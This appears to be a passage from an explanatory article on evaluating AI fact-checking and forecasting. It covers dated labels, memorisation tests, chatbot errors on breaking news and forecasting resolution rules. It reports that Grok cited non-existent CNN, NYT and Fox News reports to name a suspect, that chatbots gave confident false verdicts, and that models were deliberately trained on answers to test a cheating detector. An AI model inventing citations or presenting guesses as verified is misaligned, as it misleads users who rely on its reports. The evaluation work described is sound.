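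For five of the six models, macro-F1 differed by about 4.9 points or more between flagged and unflagged claims. The largest gap was 11.34 points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash. These gaps do not measure how much contamination raised the overall scores. That effect is easier to calculate for accuracy. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right on 74.6% of the flagged claims and 66.8% of the rest, but only a fifth of the claims were flagged, so removing them lowers its overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. For all six models, the reduction is between 1 and 3.2 points.

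Some of that gap may be unrelated to memory, since a claim that any reader of the US Constitution can refute is easier for everyone. He and colleagues checked that the two groups were similar in topic and style, but not that they were equally hard. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest macro-F1 on the flagged claims and GPT-5.2 had the highest on the others, but the three best models on those other claims were within about 0.3 points of each other.

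Newer claims are still useful, because the models reproduced clearly less of the professional evidence for them than for AVeriTeC's claims from 2020. But a claim's date doesn't show how much of the answer already existed, so an evaluator who wants claims that nobody could settle from memory has to look for them directly. When He et al. removed every claim that any measure had flagged for any model, 154 of their 901 claims remained.

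### The same fault in tests of forecasters

Evaluators of AI forecasters face the same difficulty. Many use backtests, in which a system predicts a past event as if it had not happened yet. A backtest gives results at once, whereas a real forecast may take months to grade. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that temporal leakage makes backtest results hard to trust.

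Even with a perfect search filter, the choice of questions can leak the answer. Suppose an evaluator in December 2026 collects questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" and keeps those with a known outcome. Nearly all the answers will be yes, since a "no" is usually not certain until 2030. Or suppose a test question dated March 2025 is whether a power cut will hit the whole Spanish mainland that spring. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that in March, so its presence in the test is a strong hint that the power cut happened.

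Judging an unsettled news claim is close to forecasting. Anyone who called the solar theory false in May 2025 was in effect predicting what the experts would report. Asking the system before the outcome exists and storing its answer avoids both kinds of leak, but the evaluator must then wait for the outcome to grade it.

### LiveFact's two labels for one claim

Excluding later evidence is not enough if the gold label still reflects it, because a verdict like DW's "Unproven" would still count as an error. The remedy is a second label based on the evidence available on the verdict's date.

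To build the test in *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 737 events from the world section of Google News in November 2025, along with 25,064 web pages about them. They sorted each event's pages by date into three cumulative evidence sets. The first contains pages dated up to three days before the headline, the second adds pages up to the headline date, and the third adds pages up to three days after it.

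OpenAI's o4-mini language model then wrote 4,392 claims about the events, about a third each "Real", "Fake" and "Ambiguous". In one event, debris damaged the return capsule of three Chinese astronauts and left them stranded in orbit. The real claim reported this and the plan to send an empty spacecraft for them. The fake one was that, according to a leaked bulletin, they had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. The ambiguous one was that China had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to suit prime-time television, a motive no outsider could confirm. The researchers reviewed the claims in at least three rounds and replaced those they could not agree on.

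Each claim has one fixed label that records the final outcome. It also has a dated label for each evidence set, recording what a human expert could conclude from that set alone.

| Label based on | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to three days before the headline | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| Evidence up to the headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Evidence up to three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |
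| Final status (the fixed label) | 1,468 | 1,451 | 1,473 |

LiveFact grades the same answer against both the fixed label and the dated one. With the earliest evidence, GPT-5.2's answers were right 47.6% of the time by the fixed label and 80.7% by the dated one. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 44.9% and 23.7%. An evaluator using only the fixed label would have judged the two models about equally good.

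Guessing can also earn a model substantial credit. Llama gave about 1,970 correct answers by the fixed label but about 1,040 by the dated label. At least 930 of the answers that were correct by the fixed label, nearly half, must therefore have been "Real" or "Fake" guesses on claims that the evidence could not yet settle.

### What the dated label rewards

Dated labels can also make accuracy misleading. In the earliest set, 3,698 of 4,392 claims are labelled "Ambiguous", so a program that always gave that answer would be right 84% of the time. None of the models was more accurate. Macro-F1 is more informative here because it weights all three labels equally, and the program would score zero on the other two.

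| | Accuracy before the event, fixed label | Accuracy before the event, dated label | Macro-F1 before the event, dated label | Accuracy three days after, fixed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 80.7% | 64.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3% | 66.7% | 54.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.9% | 23.7% | 33.5% | 69.8% |
| Always "Ambiguous" | 33.5% | 84.2% | 30.5% | 33.5% |

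Xu and colleagues subtract the first column from the second and call the difference a "reasoning gap". They interpret a large positive gap as awareness of uncertainty. But the program that always answers "Ambiguous" would have a gap of 51 points, larger than any model's. Among the 18 models in the main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, and it was right on only half the claims once the evidence had come in. A high score on early evidence is impressive only if the system also gives definite verdicts later, as GPT-5.2 mostly did.

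The overall ranking also rewards lucky guesses, because two of the 12 scores it averages grade the pre-event answers against the fixed label. Xu and colleagues warn against reading those two scores as measures of fact-checking ability. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B ranked first with 72.4 and GPT-5.2 ranked fourth with 71.5, but without the two pre-event scores both models average 76.8.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test in December 2025 with 4,222 new claims and eight open-weight models. On the earliest evidence, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 43.5% and 82.8% under the two labels, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 44.9% and 22.6%. Always answering "Ambiguous" would again have beaten every model on accuracy, with 83.7%. Qwen3-235B kept its overall lead, though this round did not include OpenAI's models. All the models in both rounds date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are more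 useful for comparing the two labels than for judging current systems.

### Caution, refusals and headlines

GPT-5.2's errors were mostly on the side of caution. When evidence was limited to the headline date, 1,390 claims had the dated label "Fake". GPT-5.2 called only three of them real, but it called 147 ambiguous and gave no answer for another 83. Xu and colleagues attribute the missing answers to its safety filters. A user would mind a cautious answer less than a false story presented as true, but accuracy counts both equally as errors.

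Some of the caution may have been correct. To respect copyright, LiveFact keeps only the titles, sources and dates of web pages, so the models judge from headlines. One fake claim was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered that the coverage did not corroborate this and called it ambiguous. Xu and colleagues count that as over-caution because they say the evidence contradicts the claim. But headlines about a truce rarely rule out a private demand. When they don't, the claim is "Fake" because a model invented it, and "Ambiguous" fits the evidence better.

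### A check for memorised answers

LiveFact also tests for contamination. A language model replaces the names in a claim and its evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", and leaves the rest of the story unchanged. A system that reasons from the evidence should give the same verdict. Xu and colleagues multiply the drop in the score by the share of verdicts that change and by 100.

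To try this out, they deliberately trained three models on LiveFact's answers. One of them, Qwen3-30B, went from 77.0% to 99.9% on the latest evidence. Averaged over the different evidence sets and labels, its score fell by 15.2 points when the names changed, and 34% of its verdicts flipped:

0.152 × 0.340 × 100 ≈ 5.2

The result was 0.08 for the same model without the extra training, so the check clearly detects this kind of cheating, but it can't correct for it. With the names changed, the trained model still scored 84.8% on the latest evidence, against 71.4% for the untrained one, so it must have learned more than the names. The experiment also used an extreme case, in which the model had been trained on the exact claims and labels. A model whose training data merely included news from November 2025 might be harder to detect.

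### Machine-written claims and a three-day horizon

LiveFact does not use rumours that people actually spread. Its prompts told o4-mini to make fake claims plausible and to build ambiguous ones with techniques such as stating a public figure's private motive as fact. A system could learn to recognise those techniques, as systems learned to spot the added "not" in FEVER. Real rumours are also messier. The false story about REN, for example, had a named source and the backing of Reuters.

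The earliest evidence set ends before the event that the claim describes, so the verdict's date *t*₂ comes before the claim's date *t*₁. This does not happen when people ask a chatbot about the news. The set therefore mainly tests whether a system detects that nobody has reported the event. The hardest moment for a real user is an hour or two into a story, when some of the reports are wrong. LiveFact can't isolate that moment because it sorts evidence only by day.

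LiveFact also includes almost no claims that took long to settle. Of the 2,919 claims with a fixed label of "Real" or "Fake", all but 16 had become decidable within three days. Xu and colleagues chose this window because reporting peaks within 48 to 72 hours and later coverage added little in their pilot studies. That may be true of most events, but the solar claim took more than ten months to settle. A good score on LiveFact is therefore weak evidence of performance on claims with such long delays.

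### JSFactCheckBench and the reference time

An evidence cutoff limits what a system may read. It can differ from the reference time, which is the date as of which the claim is judged. The solar claim is always about 28 April 2025, but a later cutoff changes its correct label. For a claim such as "Alice is the CEO of Company X", a different reference time can change the answer.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) give every label a reference time and tell the system what it is. The reference time is the date the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim names another. Their dataset, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims taken from AI models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. By their count, the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, about half of those within a year.

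They also fixed the permitted sources in advance. The list has 1,397 web domains, drawn from Japanese public bodies, universities, companies, news organisations and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. It leaves out two fact-checking sites whose articles might reveal a verdict. Verdicts can still leak, since newspapers also report what fact-checkers find, but other evaluators can see exactly where the annotators were allowed to look. Listed sites aren't necessarily accurate. An equivalent list for Spain would probably have included Red Eléctrica's website, which is not a neutral source on whether the company caused the blackout.

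Three professional annotators inspected the same pages, up to ten per claim, and independently judged whether the pages supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough evidence. Niwa and colleagues let a "supported" or "refuted" label override "not enough evidence", because a passage found by one annotator is still evidence even if the other two missed it. A claim was therefore labeled "supported" if one annotator found support and the other two found nothing. The majority decided only when annotators disagreed between "supported" and "refuted".

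The rule removes many labels that only reflect a poor search, but it also lets one annotator's misreading override the labels of two careful colleagues. To check for such misreadings, two more annotators reviewed 50 claims with the passages behind the labels. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. This suggests that the annotators generally read the passages correctly, but the sample is small enough that the true agreement rate could easily be several points lower.

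Annotators make an exception for claims that something has not happened, such as the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced a date for extreme heat. They mark such a claim "supported" when they find no trace of the event in any of the pages. This is sensible for official announcements, which leave traces. It would be risky for a claim that a company had not hidden a fault, because one would expect to find no trace whether the claim was true or false.

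Even with these rules, 29% of the claims ended up as "not enough evidence", against 8% in AVeriTeC. This is probably because the claims come from chatbots' answers and no fact-checker had picked them for being checkable. Only two claims had no permitted page, so empty searches can't explain the difference.

### What stating the date changed

Niwa and colleagues tested six models with and without the reference time in the prompt. Including it made a statistically significant difference for three of them in at least one set-up, sometimes raising scores and sometimes lowering them. Llama-3.1-Swallow, a Japanese version of a Meta model, gained the most. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.458 to 0.521 when it had to choose among several pages. Qwen3-Swallow's fell from 0.695 to 0.666 when it received the exact passage. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and a third Japanese model, LLM-jp-4, showed no significant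 change.

Niwa and colleagues suggest that the affected models may link some of their knowledge to dates and adjust accordingly. The experiment is a weak test of this, because more than half of the questions have answers that don't change and the stated date was recent (15 February 2026 in their examples). A model that received current web pages could usually judge by them without being given the date. A stronger test would give one claim several reference times with different right answers and check whether the model's verdict changes to match.

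How the models received the evidence mattered more. When they were given the deciding passage, the six scored within 0.08 of each other. When they had to find it among up to ten pages, the range grew to 0.25, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored well above the others. A verdict can therefore be wrong for its date even though the evidence was available, and a grader can detect this only if the dataset records which pages the system had.

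JSFactCheckBench has a single reference time per claim, so it can't show how a verdict should have changed as a story developed. Annotation cost about $7.50 per claim, so labelling the full set at three dates would cost roughly $44,000, which a large AI developer could afford. It would be harder to collect the evidence, which has to be saved as the story unfolds, before publishers edit or delete their pages. Each date would also need its own annotators, because someone who has read the final report can't judge the early evidence as if they hadn't.

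## How AI systems have judged news as it broke

Users of X can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether it is true. The question and answer are public and timestamped, so researchers can study the verdicts users received without simulating an earlier date. Renault and colleagues, cited by Wack and Warren, counted about 1.56 million such requests in English to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025.

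### Grok's verdicts on questioned posts

For their own study, Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true". This gave them 47,899 queries. They kept the 36,675 about posts that were still online and were not replies, and they recovered Grok's answer to 30,390 of those. Grok typically answered within a minute. When a post eventually received a Community Note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

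A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the answers into "true", "false", "mixed" and "declined". The "declined" category included answers in which Grok reported that it could not verify the post. Two people coded 100 of the answers as a check. They agreed with each other on 84% and with Claude on 74%. When a person and Claude both chose "true" or "false", they agreed about 96% of the time, so most of the disagreement was about what counted as "mixed".

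Of the 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%. The figure of 51.4% true excludes the last two groups. Claude may have missed some refusals, since the two people who checked 100 answers found seven and six, while Claude found one. Even 7% would be low for a system people consult before a correction exists. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source.

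### Why fact-checkers say "true" so much less often

Part of the gap between Grok's 51.4% and the professional fact-checkers' 8.0% comes from how Wack and Warren calculated the two shares. The 8.0% is a share of all verdicts, including "partially true" and "misleading", while the 51.4% excludes Grok's mixed verdicts. Including them lowers Grok's share to about 41%, and counting "mostly true" as true raises the fact-checkers' share to 11%, which still leaves a gap of about 30 points.

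Grok's mistakes can't explain much of it. If only 8% of the posts that Grok called true or false were really true, at least 84% of its "true" verdicts would have to be wrong. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model with web search independently judge a sample of 600 queries. Where it reached a clear answer, it disagreed with 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 20% of its "false" ones. Correcting Grok's verdicts with these results changed the share of true ones by only about three percentage points.

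The two models may make the same mistakes, so human ratings are a better check. Renault and colleagues found that, on 188 posts rated by three hired fact-checkers, an earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

Most of the gap therefore comes from who chooses the claims, since X users also ask about true stories that sound unlikely. But the judges also differ, since Wack and Warren counted an answer as "true" if Grok affirmed the claim with minor caveats, while PolitiFact might rate the same claim "mostly true" or "half true".

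These figures don't measure whether Grok's verdicts were justified when it gave them. Judging that requires knowing what evidence was public at the time, which is easier to establish for a single event.

### The Israel-Iran fighting of June 2025

In the first days of the Israel-Iran war, a video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, drew over 6.8 million views on X. The person who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to ask Grok. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed 312 of Grok's replies. Until a Community Note pointed out that the video was AI-generated, 31% of the replies said it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Some attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on the airport on 4 May.

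Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. The evidence could hardly have changed in that time, so at least some of the answers were unfounded. Once the note appeared, Grok cited it in 67 replies, though in a few others it still called the video real.

Grok was more careful with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it could not verify this. It could have been more sceptical, because the same user had posted the story as an April Fool's joke. But if these careful answers were scored against a later label of "false", they would count as errors, as would DW's "Unproven".

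AI systems continued to make similar mistakes during the 2026 war with Iran. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* describes a video of an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza that people shared as footage of Iranian strikes on Israel. Grok misidentified the video as recent footage from Tehran.

### The shooting of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. In *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, collected chatbots' answers from the following hours. A day after Kirk was pronounced dead, Perplexity's X account told a user that he was "still alive". Grok described authentic footage of the shooting as edited or staged satire. Futurism reported that Grok later acknowledged the death but then again claimed that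 Kirk was alive.

Kirk's death was public knowledge, but the gunman was still at large and had not been publicly identified. When users asked about a rumour naming a Utah Democrat, Grok replied that he was the alleged suspect, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of those outlets had reported it. The man, a 77-year-old retired banker, told the New York Times the next day that he had been in Toronto during the shooting.

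People also cited AI answers as evidence for other claims. Pro-Kremlin sources alleged that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies, and people spreading the story cited a Google AI summary that falsely said he had been added in 2024. NewsGuard searched the list and did not find him. Google acknowledged that the summary had violated its policies. A chatbot searching the web that week could have found the summary's false statement and treated it as confirmation of the story.

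### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro and flew him out of the country. The news was public the same day. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) covered the operation and President Trump's statement that the United States would "run" Venezuela.

Hours after the raid that captured Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and suggested that any reports of his capture probably came from misinformation. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google answered correctly.

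Wired blamed the errors on old training data, which ended in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that the cause was a failure to search the web. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. One repeat is weak evidence, and more information was online by then, but two other companies' systems had answered correctly on the day. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

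### How audits decide what counts as a failure

These incidents attracted attention because the answers were very bad, so they don't show how often chatbots fail. Audits do give failure rates, but these depend on which questions the auditors ask and what they count as a failure.

NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on ten false claims from its catalogue (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). For each claim, NewsGuard's researchers write a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Euronews (2025) reports that they record whether the chatbot repeats the claim, or refuses to answer and so fails to debunk it.

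NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they did not answer fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining answers were debunks, the debunking rate rose from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse therefore depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. A refusal is probably better for someone who would then look elsewhere. But the drop in refusals doesn't explain the whole increase in false answers, because the share of false answers among answered prompts also rose, from 26% to 35%.

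In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Every claim in these tests was false, so ChatGPT's reply "That didn't happen" would have been a good answer to any of the questions.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They asked one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, and used no malicious prompts. NPR used NewsGuard's fact-checks to judge whether each answer opened by correcting the claim, accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that met all three criteria counted as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".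 The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

NPR counted muddled answers as failures, and a bare refusal would have failed all three questions. Google objected that many of the failed answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. Their rarity matters for estimating how often ordinary users get wrong answers, but less for comparing products. NPR also put the questions to search engines. Their first page of results left the false story unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above those results did worse still.

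*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. The journalists had instructions to judge each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, so later developments would not count against it. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant problem with accuracy in 20%. The study excluded refusals, but the chatbots refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the wider set.

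The 45% figure is a poor measure of false answers because its largest component was bad sourcing, and each prompt had asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material. The raters also worked for publishers with an interest in how AI companies treat their work. But the most difficult questions are informative. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had kept changing, and in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organisers had fixed the questions well in advance, so few were about stories still breaking at the time.

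Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on fresh news. Over 14 days in February 2026, they used Gemini 3 Flash to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles published the same day, in six languages. Four of the chatbots were right more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6%, though having written the questions may have helped it slightly. On a later day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average when the chatbots had to answer without options. When the researchers put subtle false premises into the questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%.

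| Audit | Where the right answer came from | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Its own catalogue of false claims | Counted as failing to debunk, but reported separately | 35% repeated the false claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | NewsGuard's fact-checks | Would count as failures | About 75% debunked it |
| EBU, May–June 2025 | Journalists' view of the facts on the day | Left out | 20% had significant accuracy problems |
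| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | A BBC article from the same day | Wrong if no choice could be read after retries | 69% to 96% correct |

Full Fact comes closest to testing how a verdict changes as evidence arrives. Since February 2026, it has asked chatbots about claims just before publishing its fact-checks and again afterwards. In the first five months, it found 39 major errors. Several models accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real, but all of them corrected themselves after the fact-check came out. Two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, after it had been fact-checked. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

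Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. It tested the models through developer interfaces, and OpenAI objected that this was not the usual ChatGPT experience. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact had contacted it, so the published fact-checks may have helped.

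### Which faults a later label can reveal

Some of these errors came from stale knowledge. In late May 2025, the EBU study found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, more than a month after his death. Copilot gave the date he died in the same answer. A label made the same day would expose an error like this as reliably as a later one, because the right answer is already public. Neither label can show whether the system failed to search or searched and ignored what it found. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of errors to retrieval, meaning the chatbot had found the wrong source or no useful one.

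Trust in poor sources is harder to detect, because a later label reveals it only when the source turns out to be wrong. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, and it attributed the story to the magazine Le Point. The real source was a fake Le Point video spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

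If the label comes from the same early reporting, as it could have with the false REN story, it may not reveal the error. Suzgun and colleagues' questions have this weakness in principle, although most were about details unlikely to change, such as the host city of peace talks.

The third fault is confidence that the evidence does not support. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested models from 2024 on claims from invented news stories. With search results, GPT-4 left fewer claims unjudged but gave more wrong verdicts, and it often guessed even when the search had returned nothing.

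Checking an answer against a later label exposes such a guess only if it turns out to be wrong. If the rumour about the retired banker had been true, Grok's answer would have counted as correct, even though it cited reports that did not exist. Under a label based on that day's evidence, like those in LiveFact, the answer would have counted as wrong either way. NewsGuard could also expose the false citation without knowing who the gunman was, by checking whether CNN, the New York Times or Fox News had named the banker.

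## How forecasting questions are written so that they can be settled

Organizers of forecasting tournaments also grade statements made before anyone knows the answer. They avoid many of the arguments fact-checkers have over labels because they decide how to grade a forecast before anyone makes one. Each question comes with resolution criteria, the rules for determining its answer. The official decision under those rules is called the resolution.

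### The parts of a question

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical example of whether "CDC-reported U.S. measles cases in 2025" would reach at least 2,000 by 31 December. The question has a source (the CDC, the US public health agency), a threshold and a deadline. But two careful readers of the headline could still disagree about the answer if the total passed 2,000 only in January, when the CDC counted the last December cases. The detailed criteria under the headline have to prevent such disagreements.

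Metaculus, an online platform that collects probability forecasts from thousands of people, publishes advice on writing questions that can be settled. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms even if it feels pedantic, to say how borderline cases count, and to choose a source that will still be publishing when the question ends. Writers should also name a fallback in case it isn't. If a source stops publishing anyway, the site's administrators look for an equivalent, unless the question forbids that. They reject most questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to settle.

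If a question doesn't name the source that will settle it, the outcome can depend on which source is chosen. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a test of an AI trading system on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. The researchers dropped a market that depended on a ranking of AI models because the rules did not specify which ranking counted. Published rankings can disagree on the same day, so forecasters would have had to predict which one Kalshi would use.

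Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question once it has opened. The criteria exist before the verdict *v* on date *t*₂, and the label *g* on date *t*₃ must be assigned according to them. A fact-checker, by contrast, usually decides what a word like "most" requires while writing the verdict, with the evidence already available.

### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus also asks question writers to apply a test that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question fails if someone who could see the whole future would have to ask what the writer meant before answering.

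The question "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" is too vague to settle, because governments now fight without declaring war and call it something else. "Will the US decline as a world power?" is also too vague. Metaculus suggests asking several narrower questions instead, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP ranking before 2050, or whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency. Both can be settled, but neither is what most people mean by decline, and one answer could indicate decline while the other does not.

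Tetlock's interest in how forecasting questions are written came from running tournaments. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had several teams forecast world events. The intelligence services chose the questions, on subjects such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. There were more than 200 questions by the time of *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Teams updated their probabilities daily, and IARPA scored them by the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock co-led, won. Its best methods for combining volunteers' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

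That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were, but a contest like this could have a winner only because the teams had agreed to the same questions and the same way of settling them. Many important questions don't fit this format. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends combining questions that resolve cleanly but may not matter much with important ones that may never resolve cleanly.

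### When nobody gets a score

Some questions still turn out to have no fair answer, so the platform cancels them and scores nobody. Metaculus resolves such a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording does not cover them.

When a question can't be settled, the reason is often that an unstated assumption has failed, such as that an agency would keep measuring something in the same way. Other questions can only resolve "Yes" or not at all, because only proof that something happened can end them. Forecasters know this, so they should all say "Yes" whatever they believe. Metaculus may annul such a question even when the proof arrives, since the scores would reward people for noticing the flaw.

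Resolving a forecasting question as "Ambiguous" is similar to labeling a claim "not enough evidence" in a fact-checking dataset, but the two are scored differently. In LiveFact, the test with dated labels, a system earns credit for answering "Ambiguous" when the evidence can't settle a claim. On Metaculus, a forecaster who correctly expected that nobody would ever find out the answer earns nothing. Rewarding that foresight requires a separate question, such as whether an official inquiry will reach a conclusion by a certain date.

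### Rewriting "the strike destroyed the facility"

Suppose a news site reports on 4 March 2027 that "the strike destroyed the facility", a day after aircraft bombed a uranium-enrichment plant at Varen, an invented place. Even a clairvoyant could not judge this claim without knowing what "destroyed" means. Making the claim resolvable takes five steps, and each removes something that a reader of the original would have understood.

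| Step | The claim after this step | Meaning lost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the event and the object | The air strike of 3 March destroyed the enrichment plant at Varen | Anything the reporter meant about the rest of the site, such as stored uranium |
| Define "destroyed" and set a threshold | From April to September, the plant's output stays below 10% of its earlier rate | The physical damage, whether it is permanent, and the strike as its cause |
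| Name a source | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that output stayed below 10% | The state of the plant itself, as opposed to what inspectors write about it |
| Set a deadline | The IAEA reports this by 31 December | Whatever inspectors find out later |
| Add a fallback and an annulment rule | If the IAEA reports nothing, three named analysts decide from satellite images | Certainty about anything under a roof or underground |

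The finished question might read:

> Will the IAEA report that the Varen plant's average output from 1 April to 30 September 2027 was below 10% of the last rate it reported before 3 March 2027? The IAEA must report this between 1 October and 31 December 2027 (UTC). If it reports an output of 10% or more, the question resolves as No. If it publishes no finding by the deadline, the majority view of three analysts, named here, decides. If they cannot tell, the question is annulled.

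The question needs separate conditions for "Yes" and "No". Otherwise, it would resolve "No" if the IAEA lost access to the site, and a grader would treat the inspectors' silence as proof that the plant had survived.

This version can still resolve "Yes" after a strike that destroyed almost nothing of value. Suppose the operator had moved the centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) to another site in February. The bombs would hit an empty hall and output would stay at zero, so the question would resolve "Yes". Adding a second question helps: "Will the IAEA report, by the same deadline, that the strike damaged at least half of the plant's centrifuges beyond repair?"

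| | At least half the centrifuges ruined | Fewer than half ruined |
|---|---|---|
| Output below 10% | "Destroyed" in most people's sense | The operator had moved or switched off the machines |
| Output at 10% or more | The operator replaced the machines quickly | The plant survived |

The original sentence has a clear label only in the top-left and bottom-right cells. For the other two, a dataset maker would have to decide whether "destroyed" refers to the machines or the output, and should do so before the reports come out. An evaluator can also avoid that decision by asking a chatbot on 4 March to give a probability for each question, then grading both probabilities.

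### Strict wording against plain sense

A common problem with forecasting questions is that the written rules don't match the headline. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions a Kalshi market where traders lost money because of such a mismatch. It also reports that on Metaculus it is not uncommon for a question's official answer to differ from the obvious one because of something most people would call a technicality. Reviewers using Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* check that a headline neither overstates nor understates the question's criteria, which should catch some of these cases.

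Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a contract. Two people who read them carefully should be forecasting the same thing, and an administrator who follows the spirit of a question rather than its text penalises forecasters who relied on the text. This argument is strong when prizes or money depend on the result, but weaker for someone testing a news chatbot, whose users care about the question's plain meaning.

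Loose wording can also make a question hard to settle. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling meat grown from cells for under $100 by about the end of 2021. When the time came, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" selling something, or as a restaurant, and the parties had to appoint an arbiter. *Systematizing epistemics* describes how question writers can either write out the details at the start or state their intention and set up a procedure for deciding details later. The second approach stays closer to the question's plain meaning, but forecasters must also predict how the arbiter will rule.

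### How ForecastBench grades questions that are still open

Good criteria ensure that a question can be graded eventually, but an evaluator may want a score sooner. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a running test of AI forecasters that gives provisional scores. It uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, which rules out temporal leakage.

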